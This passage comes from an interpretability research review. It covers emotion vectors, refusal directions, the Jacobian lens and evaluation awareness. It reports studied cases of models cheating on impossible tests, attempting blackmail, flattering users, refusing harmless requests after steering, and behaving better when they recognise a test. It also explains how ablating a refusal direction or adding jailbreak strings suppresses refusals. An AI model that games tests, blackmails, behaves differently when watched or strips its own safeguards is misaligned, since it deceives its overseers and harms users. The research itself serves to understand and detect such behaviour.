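A second set of experiments used programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. The "desperate" reading rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 per cent, and steering with "calm" lowered it. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated amid outbursts in capital letters. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating by just as much, but the model's reasoning was sometimes composed and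 methodical. Checking only the text for signs of emotion would therefore have missed some of the effect. Sofroniew and colleagues also report a causal effect on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

As with the desperation feature in Haiku 4.5, these results don't show that desperation causes the blackmail that occurs without steering, here in 22 per cent of runs. Steering towards "calm" can't show this either, because it might prevent blackmail whatever its cause. A more direct test would be to hold the "desperate" reading at an ordinary level in those runs, leave "calm" alone, and see whether the blackmail stops.

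### Emotion or situation

Peiris (2026, *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*) accepts that steering with emotion vectors changes behaviour but questions what the vectors represent. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters may track a situation, such as running out of options, rather than desperation itself. Steering would then work because the vector is correlated with the model's representation of that situation.

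Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one analysis, vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, and vectors for negative emotions reduced them. A vector for perfectionism, a character trait, also reduced them. Peiris suggests that the vectors that reduced destructive actions move the model into a careful, risk-aware context. In another analysis, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose during the model's real attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. Activation of the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

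The wrong proof is weak evidence against emotion concepts, since people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, steering towards it should make the text look desperate, but a state can influence a decision without influencing the tone. The perfectionism result is stronger evidence, because it shows that the effect isn't specific to emotions. But the situational account is so flexible that almost any run would fit it once someone chose a description of the situation.

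One test Peiris proposes is whether sparse autoencoder features for cheating become active before the "desperate" reading rises. If they did, or if both rose together, Peiris would conclude that desperation is a by-product. But timing alone would not show this, because the earlier features could cause cheating by increasing desperation. Researchers would need to change one state while holding the other fixed.

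Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under an emotion's influence. They say this does not imply that the model feels anything, and none of their experiments test for feeling. Goldenberg and Gross think that even "functional emotions" is too strong. They argue that fear narrows people's attention, speeds up their decisions and prepares their bodies to act, whereas each pass through a language model has the same fixed structure. Their objection to the term is fair, but attention can still vary within that structure because it depends on the activations. The study of wrong answers below shows that a refusal-related state can change what an attention head attends to.

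### The single refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction that distinguished harmful from harmless instructions on average. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer of them, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

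In the terms used earlier, the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal on these prompts. The effect was fairly specific, since removing the direction hardly changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell consistently, perhaps because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. In Llama 2 models, removing the direction was much less effective at preventing refusal when the prompt included the developer's standing instructions, so the result also depends on context.

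Arditi and colleagues also studied the refusal direction without intervening on it. In one small model, adding a jailbreak string to harmful requests lowered the activations' projection onto the direction to about the level seen on harmless requests. Adding random strings of the same length did not. This suggests the direction matters in ordinary runs and not only under steering, but the evidence comes from one string in one model. They describe their work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of the best way to find such directions, and say the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

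### Harm without refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness separate from the one for refusal. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations group by whether the instruction is harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they group by whether the model will refuse. A harmful request that the model accepts therefore resembles other harmful requests at the first position and harmless ones at the second.

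Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, with "No" or "Certainly" as the possible answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

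The harmfulness result is convincing, because a push towards refusing would not produce "Certainly". The refusal result is harder to interpret. In the comments on the researchers' online post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may only promote refusal words. If so, it could push the answer towards "No" strongly enough to hide a change in the model's assessment of harm.

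Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place, so the harmfulness signal can still be used to detect harmful requests. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, a detector based on the model's own activations was 75 per cent accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) found that the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies by layer and is lowest in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

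### Several directions for refusal

Refusal involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions to control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. In every model tested, they found a cone of up to five dimensions, meaning up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal, as do their mixtures with non-negative weights.

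Directions at right angles may not act independently. When the researchers removed one of two such directions, activations in later layers also had a smaller component along the other, because those layers compute from the edited activations. The researchers therefore searched for directions that could each be removed while leaving the components along the others almost unchanged at every layer. They found several, and removing any one of them affected refusal much more than removing a random direction did, though directions found later in the search had smaller effects.

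Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms control refusal. But they trained the directions to produce particular effects, and such training can find pathways that a model does not normally use, as it did in Liu and Chen's experiments. Wollschläger and colleagues addressed a similar concern by showing that added text could also suppress one of the directions. This shows that a prompt can put the model in such a state, but because they optimised the text for that purpose, it does not show that ordinary prompts do so.

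*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful requests, while others contained prompts that were incomplete or asked for something the model cannot do. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular, yet steering along them had very similar effects. In Gemma 2 9B, all 11 directions raised refusals from 50 per cent to 92–100 per cent on prompts the model should refuse, and to 93–100 per cent on harmless ones.

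The wording of the refusals did change with the direction used. Directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and directions from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't. Analysis with a sparse autoencoder showed that the 11 directions share a core of features, which may explain why the refusal rates were so similar. The directions also draw on features specific to particular kinds of refusal. Steering with random features had much weaker effects.

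The similarity in refusal rates is less informative than it seems, because different directions cannot produce very different rates when a model refuses almost everything. One exception was Qwen 7B, where steering with the direction for incomplete requests left refusals at about their starting level of 50 per cent.

Removing directions revealed larger differences between them. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions reversed at most 14.1 per cent of refusals in a pooled test, while removing a direction built from all 11 sets reversed 81.1 per cent. Joad and colleagues report that removing the main safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but removing it reversed only 1.8 per cent of refusals in Gemma's pooled test. These results are hard to reconcile unless the pool contained few safety refusals. The experiments support the idea that refusals share a component, but it is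 unclear how much any one direction contributes.

### Wrong answers under suspected harm

In earlier notes, from November 2025, Goel and colleagues traced how suspected harm leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer questions wrongly. The model correctly answered all 129 of the two-option multiple-choice questions they wrote. When a statement that the user intended to do harm came before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, or 62 correct answers. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the model was not consistently withholding the correct answer, which would have meant choosing the wrong option every time.

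Confusion about which option is true is unlikely to explain most of the errors the model makes in a harmful context. Goel and colleagues checked a feature that is usually active on correct answers. It was weaker after a statement of harmful intent, but in 93 per cent of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. This is only a readout of the feature's activity, so the evidence is correlational.

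The interference must happen by the time the attention of certain heads is computed, not in a late layer that reverses a correct choice. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, these heads attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. If the reversal came later, they should still attend more to the correct option, but when the model suspected harm, they often attended more to the wrong one.

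The remaining explanation was that refusal features interfere with those heads. If a head's query is approximately a sum of features $q_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and a key a sum of features $k_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the attention score (the match between the two) splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$q \cdot k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j\,(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

Normally, a query feature for needing an answer and a key feature for correct answers together make a large positive contribution to the attention score. After a statement of harmful intent, a different query feature, which Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", also becomes active. In other text, this feature is active where an assistant notices harm in a request and offers something else. At a typical answer-selecting head, its interaction with key features for harm was 3.4 standard deviations below the average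 for 1,000 random pairs, and its interaction with the feature for correct answers was negligible.

Suppose the correct option is more dangerous to reveal than the wrong one, and that they normally score 3 and 1. If the interaction between refusal and harm subtracts 2.5 from the correct option's score and 0.3 from the other's, the scores become 0.5 and 0.7. The head then attends slightly more to the wrong option, even though the model's features still mark the other one as correct.

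Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same effect, which supports the proposed path through attention. General disruption to the model is a poor explanation for the recovery, since random damage should leave accuracy near 50 per cent. Goel and colleagues don't report whether the edit also changed the model's answers to other harmful requests.

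The researchers tested two further predictions. If the account is right, making the wrong option seem more harmful should lower its score and make the model more likely to choose the correct one. When they strengthened a harm feature on the wrong option, accuracy rose to 81 per cent. Weakening the same feature on the correct option should also help, as it would in the example above, but it did not do so consistently. The researchers suggest that several features across many layers may detect harm, and note that part of the activation not captured by their features also interacts with refuse-and-redirect.

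The base model, before its training as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the statements of harmful intent. Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when users list medical symptoms or ask for a fake invoice, but they ask readers to treat the findings as preliminary.

### How far the evidence goes in each case

| | Emotion concepts | Refusal | Wrong answers under suspected harm |
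|---|---|---|---|
| Can the state produce the behaviour? | Yes, under steering | Yes, under steering | Not tested directly |
| Does the behaviour depend on it? | Not established for unsteered behaviour | Largely, for refusals of harmful requests | Yes, on most of the affected questions |
| How does it act? | Unknown | Partly known; several directions contribute | Through attention, though one prediction failed |
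| Where was it tested? | One model for blackmail and cheating | 13 open models in the original study | 129 questions in one model |

The study of wrong answers comes closest to describing a mechanism because it specifies which features interact, where they do so, and what should happen when each one changes. The failed prediction shows where this account is incomplete. The evidence that the features are necessary has one weakness, because strong suppression can push a feature below its normal inactive level, which may do more than cancel its effect. Setting the feature to exactly zero would be a cleaner test.

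The refusal result is the most general but leaves more of the mechanism unexplained. Removing the refusal direction shows that later layers depend on it, but not how the model computes it or why the model still refuses some requests without it. The harmfulness direction is plausibly an earlier step in that computation. Researchers could test this by changing the harmfulness signal while holding the refusal signal fixed and checking whether the model still refuses.

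There is much stronger evidence that steering with emotion vectors affects behaviour than that the vectors explain what the model does without steering. The preference experiment narrows this gap, because the vectors' readings without steering predict both the model's choices and the effects of steering. For blackmail and cheating, the published evidence shows that the "desperate" reading rises at the expected moments and that steering changes how often the model does these things. Both findings also fit Peiris's view that the vector stands in for a situation with few options left.

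## Unspoken content: reasoning steps, introspection and recognition of tests

A model can compute things it never writes down. When asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, it may work out that the animal is a spider but write only "8". It may also recognise a safety test without mentioning it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such unspoken content in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then changed it to see what depended on it.

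### The Jacobian lens

The researchers' main tool is the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it turns an activation from the middle of the model into a ranked list of words, but it replaces the remaining layers with an estimate of their average effect, while the logit lens skips them.

A small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, alters the residual stream at the end of the model, both at position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. The rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues compute Jacobians on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and average them over passages and over both positions:

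$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the step that normally follows the last layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The second formula becomes the logit lens if $J_\ell$ is replaced with the identity matrix. The later positions matter because a model may prepare a concept several words before using it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, points out that versions of the lens restricted to the current position perform only slightly better than the logit lens.

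The Jacobian lens is hard to classify as causal or correlational evidence. Researchers fit a probe or a tuned lens to correlations, but $J_\ell$ consists of causal effects averaged over unrelated texts. Suppose that a small push along one direction raises the logit of "spider" by 2 on half of those texts and by 0 on the rest. The average effect is 1, so the lens can show "spider" on a prompt where later layers ignore that direction. The average also measures the effect on saying "spider", not on saying "8". A word that the lens shows on one prompt is therefore still only a readout there. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the method, likewise holds that only an intervention can establish what the direction does on a particular prompt.

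### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own lens direction, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. To exchange concept $a$ for concept $b$, Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V = [v_a\ \ v_b]$ and compute

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad \tilde h = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ finds the amounts of $v_a$ and $v_b$ that together best match the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps these amounts. If they are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the edit makes them 1 and 5. The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same.

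On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with one unspoken step, the answer matching the swapped-in word became the top answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

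Swapping the directions for the two animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the directions for the two answers. This is evidence that the animal swap changes a reasoning step. If it changed the answer only because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same layers. The review's author accepts this argument but found some prompts on which the two swaps worked about equally well in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

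The lens might also pick out directions that are good for steering but that the model seldom uses. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also built a vector for each unspoken step without the lens, by averaging activations over varied prompts that imply the step and subtracting the average for all steps. They then split each vector into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

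| What the swap exchanges | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|
| Lens directions of the two concepts | 60% |
| Lens part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| Remainder of the averaged vectors | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held at its normal value | 6% |

The lens part typically accounts for only 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, yet it produces most of the effect. The mediation test in the last row indicates that the remainder works mainly by changing the lens part in later layers. These results are better evidence than the first swaps alone, because the averaged vectors come from what the model does on ordinary prompts.

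Some of the other examples involve rhyming or arithmetic rather than just recalling a fact. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens shows "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model ends with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" makes the model write "the morning light", so the edit also changes the word before the rhyme. On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers in Opus 4.5, and activation patching shows effects at the same depths.

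The swaps also fail often. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one edit could serve several questions, for example by replacing France with China in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the matching answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the edit's strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded but none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was weak in the lens. The model may handle small numbers differently, or it may represent them along different directions from the number words.

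### The same word, used and unused

In another experiment, the lens gives the same reading on several tasks, but the word it shows matters only on some of them. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without naming their language. "Spanish", for example, appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through.

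Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Someone who saw only the readouts would have had no reason to expect this difference. In terms of the two-copies network described earlier, "Spanish" behaves like $h_1$ on the first two tasks and like $h_2$ on the other two.

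Information can also influence behaviour without appearing in the lens, so its absence there does not show that the model lacks it or isn't using it. When the model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks lines at about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. Yet the lens shows almost no numbers during this task, and replacing any counts in the forties with counts in the sixties does not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65.

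### Suppressing the most active words

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of at most $k$ lens directions with non-negative weights, where $k$ is usually no more than 25. They chose this number because, in the middle layers, a 26th lens direction typically improved the match to an activation no more than a random direction would. At that size, the lens directions explained at most 10 per cent of the activations' variance beyond what random directions explained. This share does not measure how much of the model's information or computation the lens directions carry.

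The researchers tested what depends on the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active lens directions at every token position, across bands of layers of different widths. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of the unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text were almost unaffected. The edit also changed the model's predictions much less on ordinary text than on the questions with an unspoken step.

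The procedure partly protects fluent text by design. The researchers never removed the direction of a word that was among the ten most likely next tokens in the unedited run, because they wanted to study reasoning rather than the final choice of word. They made the same exception for the reasoning questions, so it cannot explain the contrast between fluent text and reasoning.

The edit reduced the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer the same problems directly. Harder tasks may also be more sensitive to any disturbance, but this result suggests that difficulty is not the full explanation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps replace the ones the model would otherwise hold in its activations. There is no sharp line between the abilities that survive the edit and those that fail, however, as they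 found that removing more directions, or removing them in later layers, tended to make answers less coherent.

### Content implanted by training

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, then training it to say something in one situation might change how it reasons in situations where it doesn't say it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it on reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They trained it only on the reflections and didn't ask for any during the later tests.

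In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. In the other, the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Another model graded the answers from 0 for honest to 1 for dishonest. After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the lens before the model answered. The researchers then ablated the directions for such words in both the original and the trained model, using 176 directions in the first test and 63 in the second.

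| Dishonesty score | Original | Trained | Original, ablated | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, ablation left the original model's score unchanged and removed most of the benefit of training, shrinking the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03. In the second test, ablation made both models more dishonest, and the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the trained model's advantage must depend on something else. The review describes the training method as interesting but weak evidence for the lens, since other theories of how models work could also have motivated it.

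### Recognising a test

Gurnee and colleagues returned to the earlier scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive. While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, before it wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat" but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers collected 28 tokens like "fake" and "fictional", including "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark", and removed their directions at every position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the edit.

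| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

The model's good behaviour in the unedited runs therefore depended partly on these directions, but the edited model still refused in 93 per cent of runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues consider the result consistent with earlier findings that recognising a test makes models less likely to misbehave.

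The review offers a more mundane explanation, which is that the edit may simply stop the model from writing words such as "test". Without those words in its reasoning, the model then continues differently, whatever it had recognised before it began to write. The review's author still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it did not mention a test. If each of those runs had independently carried a 7 per cent risk of blackmail, the chance of seeing none would have been about 2 per cent. But those may also have been the runs in which the model was least likely to choose blackmail.

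The published comparison also lacks a control that removes 28 unrelated directions of similar strength. Removing "test" and similar words from the written reasoning without changing the activations would help distinguish the two explanations.

Either explanation matters for how people read test scores. Suppose that a model recognises a test in a share $r$ of runs, and misbehaves at rate $p_1$ when it does and $p_0$ when it does not. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is then

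$$r\,p_1 + (1 - r)\,p_0$$

If $p_1$ is 0 and $p_0$ is 7 per cent, a test that the model recognises 90 per cent of the time gives a rate of 0.7 per cent. In real use, where the model might suspect a test only 10 per cent of the time, the rate would be 6.3 per cent. A score of zero is thus weak evidence of safety if the model usually recognises the test. However, the 7 per cent in the experiment was measured in an edited model, which may behave differently from one that never suspected a test, so the actual $p_0$ may differ.

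Researchers can judge a test by how strongly it triggers such recognition. For Claude Opus 4.6, Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens scores of "fictional" and "simulation" with those of 100 unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered this measure in all 11 sets of tests they tried, and the drop was reliable in eight. Twelve of 16 evaluations scored higher than real programming sessions, and ten scored higher than real conversations. Because the measure is a readout, a high score shows that the model represents a test as artificial by this standard, but not that it behaves differently as a result.

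### Reporting an injected thought

A model's plausible description of its own thoughts is weak evidence that it can observe them. The model was trained on many descriptions of thoughts and can produce another without drawing on its own activations, and normally nobody knows the correct answer. In Jack Lindsey's concept-injection experiments of October 2025, the experimenter adds the direction for a known concept to the model's activations and asks the model what it notices. The experimenter can then compare the model's report with the added concept.

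Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this design. They told the model that they would inject a "thought" about a specific word on half of the trials, and that the other half were controls. They added one lens direction, such as the one for "lightning", at every token of the user's question. The model named the injected concept in most trials across 100 concepts. The text was the same whichever concept they injected, so the model could not have inferred the answer from it.

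Some success was expected, because lens directions are by definition ones that tend to make the model say a word. But the injection made the model write "lightning" only where it had to name the thought, not earlier in its answer. The researchers also built concept vectors from the model's activations when someone asks it to talk about a concept, and injected the lens part and the remainder separately. The lens part had only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance but worked nearly as well as the lens directions. The remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

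They also looked for a route from the question to the report. Some attention heads are especially good at copying lens directions from one position to another. Disabling the top 1 per cent of these heads lowered the reporting rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not.

These results concern whether the model can name an injected concept, which is easier than noticing that anything has happened. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer, in which the model claimed to have detected a thought. After that opening, the most likely next word without an injection was "elephant". Measuring detection requires letting the model answer freely and comparing injected trials with controls. A model that reports a thought in 60 per cent of injected trials and 55 per cent of controls has detected almost nothing, even if it often names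 the right concept.

Even perfect detection would not show that a model's ordinary accounts of its reasoning are accurate. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, an invited commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) recall earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers bore little resemblance to how it had added them. A model might be able to report a single concept in its activations but not the process that put it there.

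The lens sometimes seems to show a model monitoring itself. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something while copying a sentence, the forbidden concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent of these trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the model before its training as an assistant. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how people monitor their own errors. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the words may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Testing this would require removing the forbidden concept from the activations and checking whether "damn" disappears too.

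### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace proposed in a theory of the human brain. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They use "conscious" only to mean that information is available for reasoning and report, and they take no position on whether a model feels anything.

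Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, welcome the comparison but list several differences. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction. They expect the brain to have dedicated workspace cells, whereas lens directions share their neurons with everything else. People can hold only three or four items in mind, far fewer than 25 directions. This last difference may be smaller than it looks, since several directions can belong to one idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared in the lens at any time across all the middle layers, and one or two in a single layer.

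The commentators also asked whether content enters the J-space all at once, as the theory requires. Gurnee and colleagues have since tested this by replacing a country's name with a mixture of two countries' token vectors. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

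In a test from research on human consciousness, the model read a passage about croissants and the Louvre, which implies France, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" in the earlier middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing it in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. The same concept therefore has different roles at different depths, and a swap applied to all the middle layers together cannot reveal this difference.

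The differences from the brain matter for whether "workspace" is a good name, but they don't weaken the evidence that swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer, because that evidence doesn't depend on any claim about consciousness.

### Limits of the lens and later corrections

The lens has one direction per token, so it shows "phot" for "photosynthesis" and "black" for "blackmail". It also lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both limits and report that they can't make sense of some readouts. They partly solved the first problem by adding directions for about 12,700 whole words, built from activations just before each word would naturally appear. Replacing the Tchaikovsky direction with the Beethoven one changed the model's stated nationality for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But these directions sometimes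 show the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the original lens shows mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there. *R-lens* provides good evidence that the noise comes at least partly from the lens. It changes how the derivatives pass back through the layers so that errors build up less. On a question about the country where sushi originated, the corrected lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the original.

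The study also removed the directions for unspoken steps on 30 questions. In nearly all the open models tested, removing the corrected directions reduced accuracy much more than removing the original ones. The original lens therefore places the start of usable content too late. However, the experiment with mixed countries measured the abrupt change without the lens, and its results suggest that something does change about a third of the way through the model.

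In preliminary notes from Anthropic, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found further noise from some token positions, whose erratic derivatives distort the average. Their version of the lens sorts activations into groups, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. It recovers unspoken steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

Other researchers have had mixed results with the original lens. The review's author and two colleagues reproduced several of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 passages to compute the average. *J-Lens*, an online report of a failed replication, found that the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2. Part of that comparison measured how highly each lens ranked the correct answer, and Gurnee and colleagues also found their lens worse than the logit lens at predicting a model's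 next word. But the report found no advantage even on the task where the theory behind the lens predicts one. GPT-2 is small, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply to smaller models.

The review recommends using the lens more to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour than to confirm them. In a comment on the review, a reader describes testing this advice on an open model with 7 billion weights, trained to follow hints secretly. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting the hidden behaviour, and a simple method based on the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

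## Why established effects leave most behaviour unexplained

Researchers have established many causal effects in large models, but these effects account for very little of what the models do. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" can change an answer from 8 to 6, and removing one direction stops many chat models from refusing most harmful requests. The scope of a causal result is the set of prompts, models and measures for which researchers have shown it. A result that is certain within its scope can still add almost nothing to coverage, which is the share of a model's computation or behaviour that existing explanations account for.

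### Four measures of coverage

Researchers measure coverage in at least four ways:

- *Components labelled* is the share of a model's neurons or features that have a description.
- *Activation variance reconstructed* is the share of the variation in activations that a set of features reproduces.
- *Predictive performance kept* is how well the model still predicts text when the explanation replaces the part it explains.
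- *Behaviours explained* is the share of prompts or tasks for which researchers can say how the model produces its output.

The share of an activation's variance that features reconstruct can differ greatly from the share of behaviour they explain. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and later layers use only the second. Features that reproduce only the first coordinate reconstruct 90 per cent of the variance but explain none of the behaviour, while features that reproduce only the second reconstruct 10 per cent and explain all of it. The lens directions in Claude are closer to the latter case, since they hold a small share of the variance but have a large effect on answers.

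In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether written descriptions of features could replace the features' real values in a small model, Pythia 160M. They trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input, on one of the model's MLPs. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time. One language model described every feature in a sentence, and another used the descriptions to predict how active each feature would be on new text. When they ran the transcoder on these predictions instead of the real values, Pythia predicted text about as badly as when they set the transcoder's output to zero.

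The main problem was false alarms, where the predictions switched on features that should have been off. An error rate of only 1 per cent on inactive features would produce about 327 false alarms, ten times the number of features that should be on. The actual rate was around 20 per cent, which gives more than 6,500. Rescaling the predictions removed many of these but also switched off features that should have been active. A description can therefore score well on a test where half of the passages activate the feature, as in the studies described earlier, and still be too vague to run the model. The predictions came from Llama 3 8B, a fairly weak model, so better descriptions and a better predictor would probably improve the results.

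Features can also account for most of the variance in a model's activations without reliably reproducing its predictions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained features to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs in an 18-layer model, with an average error of about 11.5 per cent. When the features replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50 per cent of prompts. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, so the errors build up. The test was also demanding, because it left out prompts on which the original model was more than 80 per cent confident.

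### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing uses these features to follow a model's computation from the prompt to one output token. Anthropic published the method in March 2025, together with case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers first build a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

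$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,h_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a_{\ell'}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads, $a_\ell$ lists each feature's activation, and $\hat y_\ell$ approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and active features. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and its error was 21.7 per cent.

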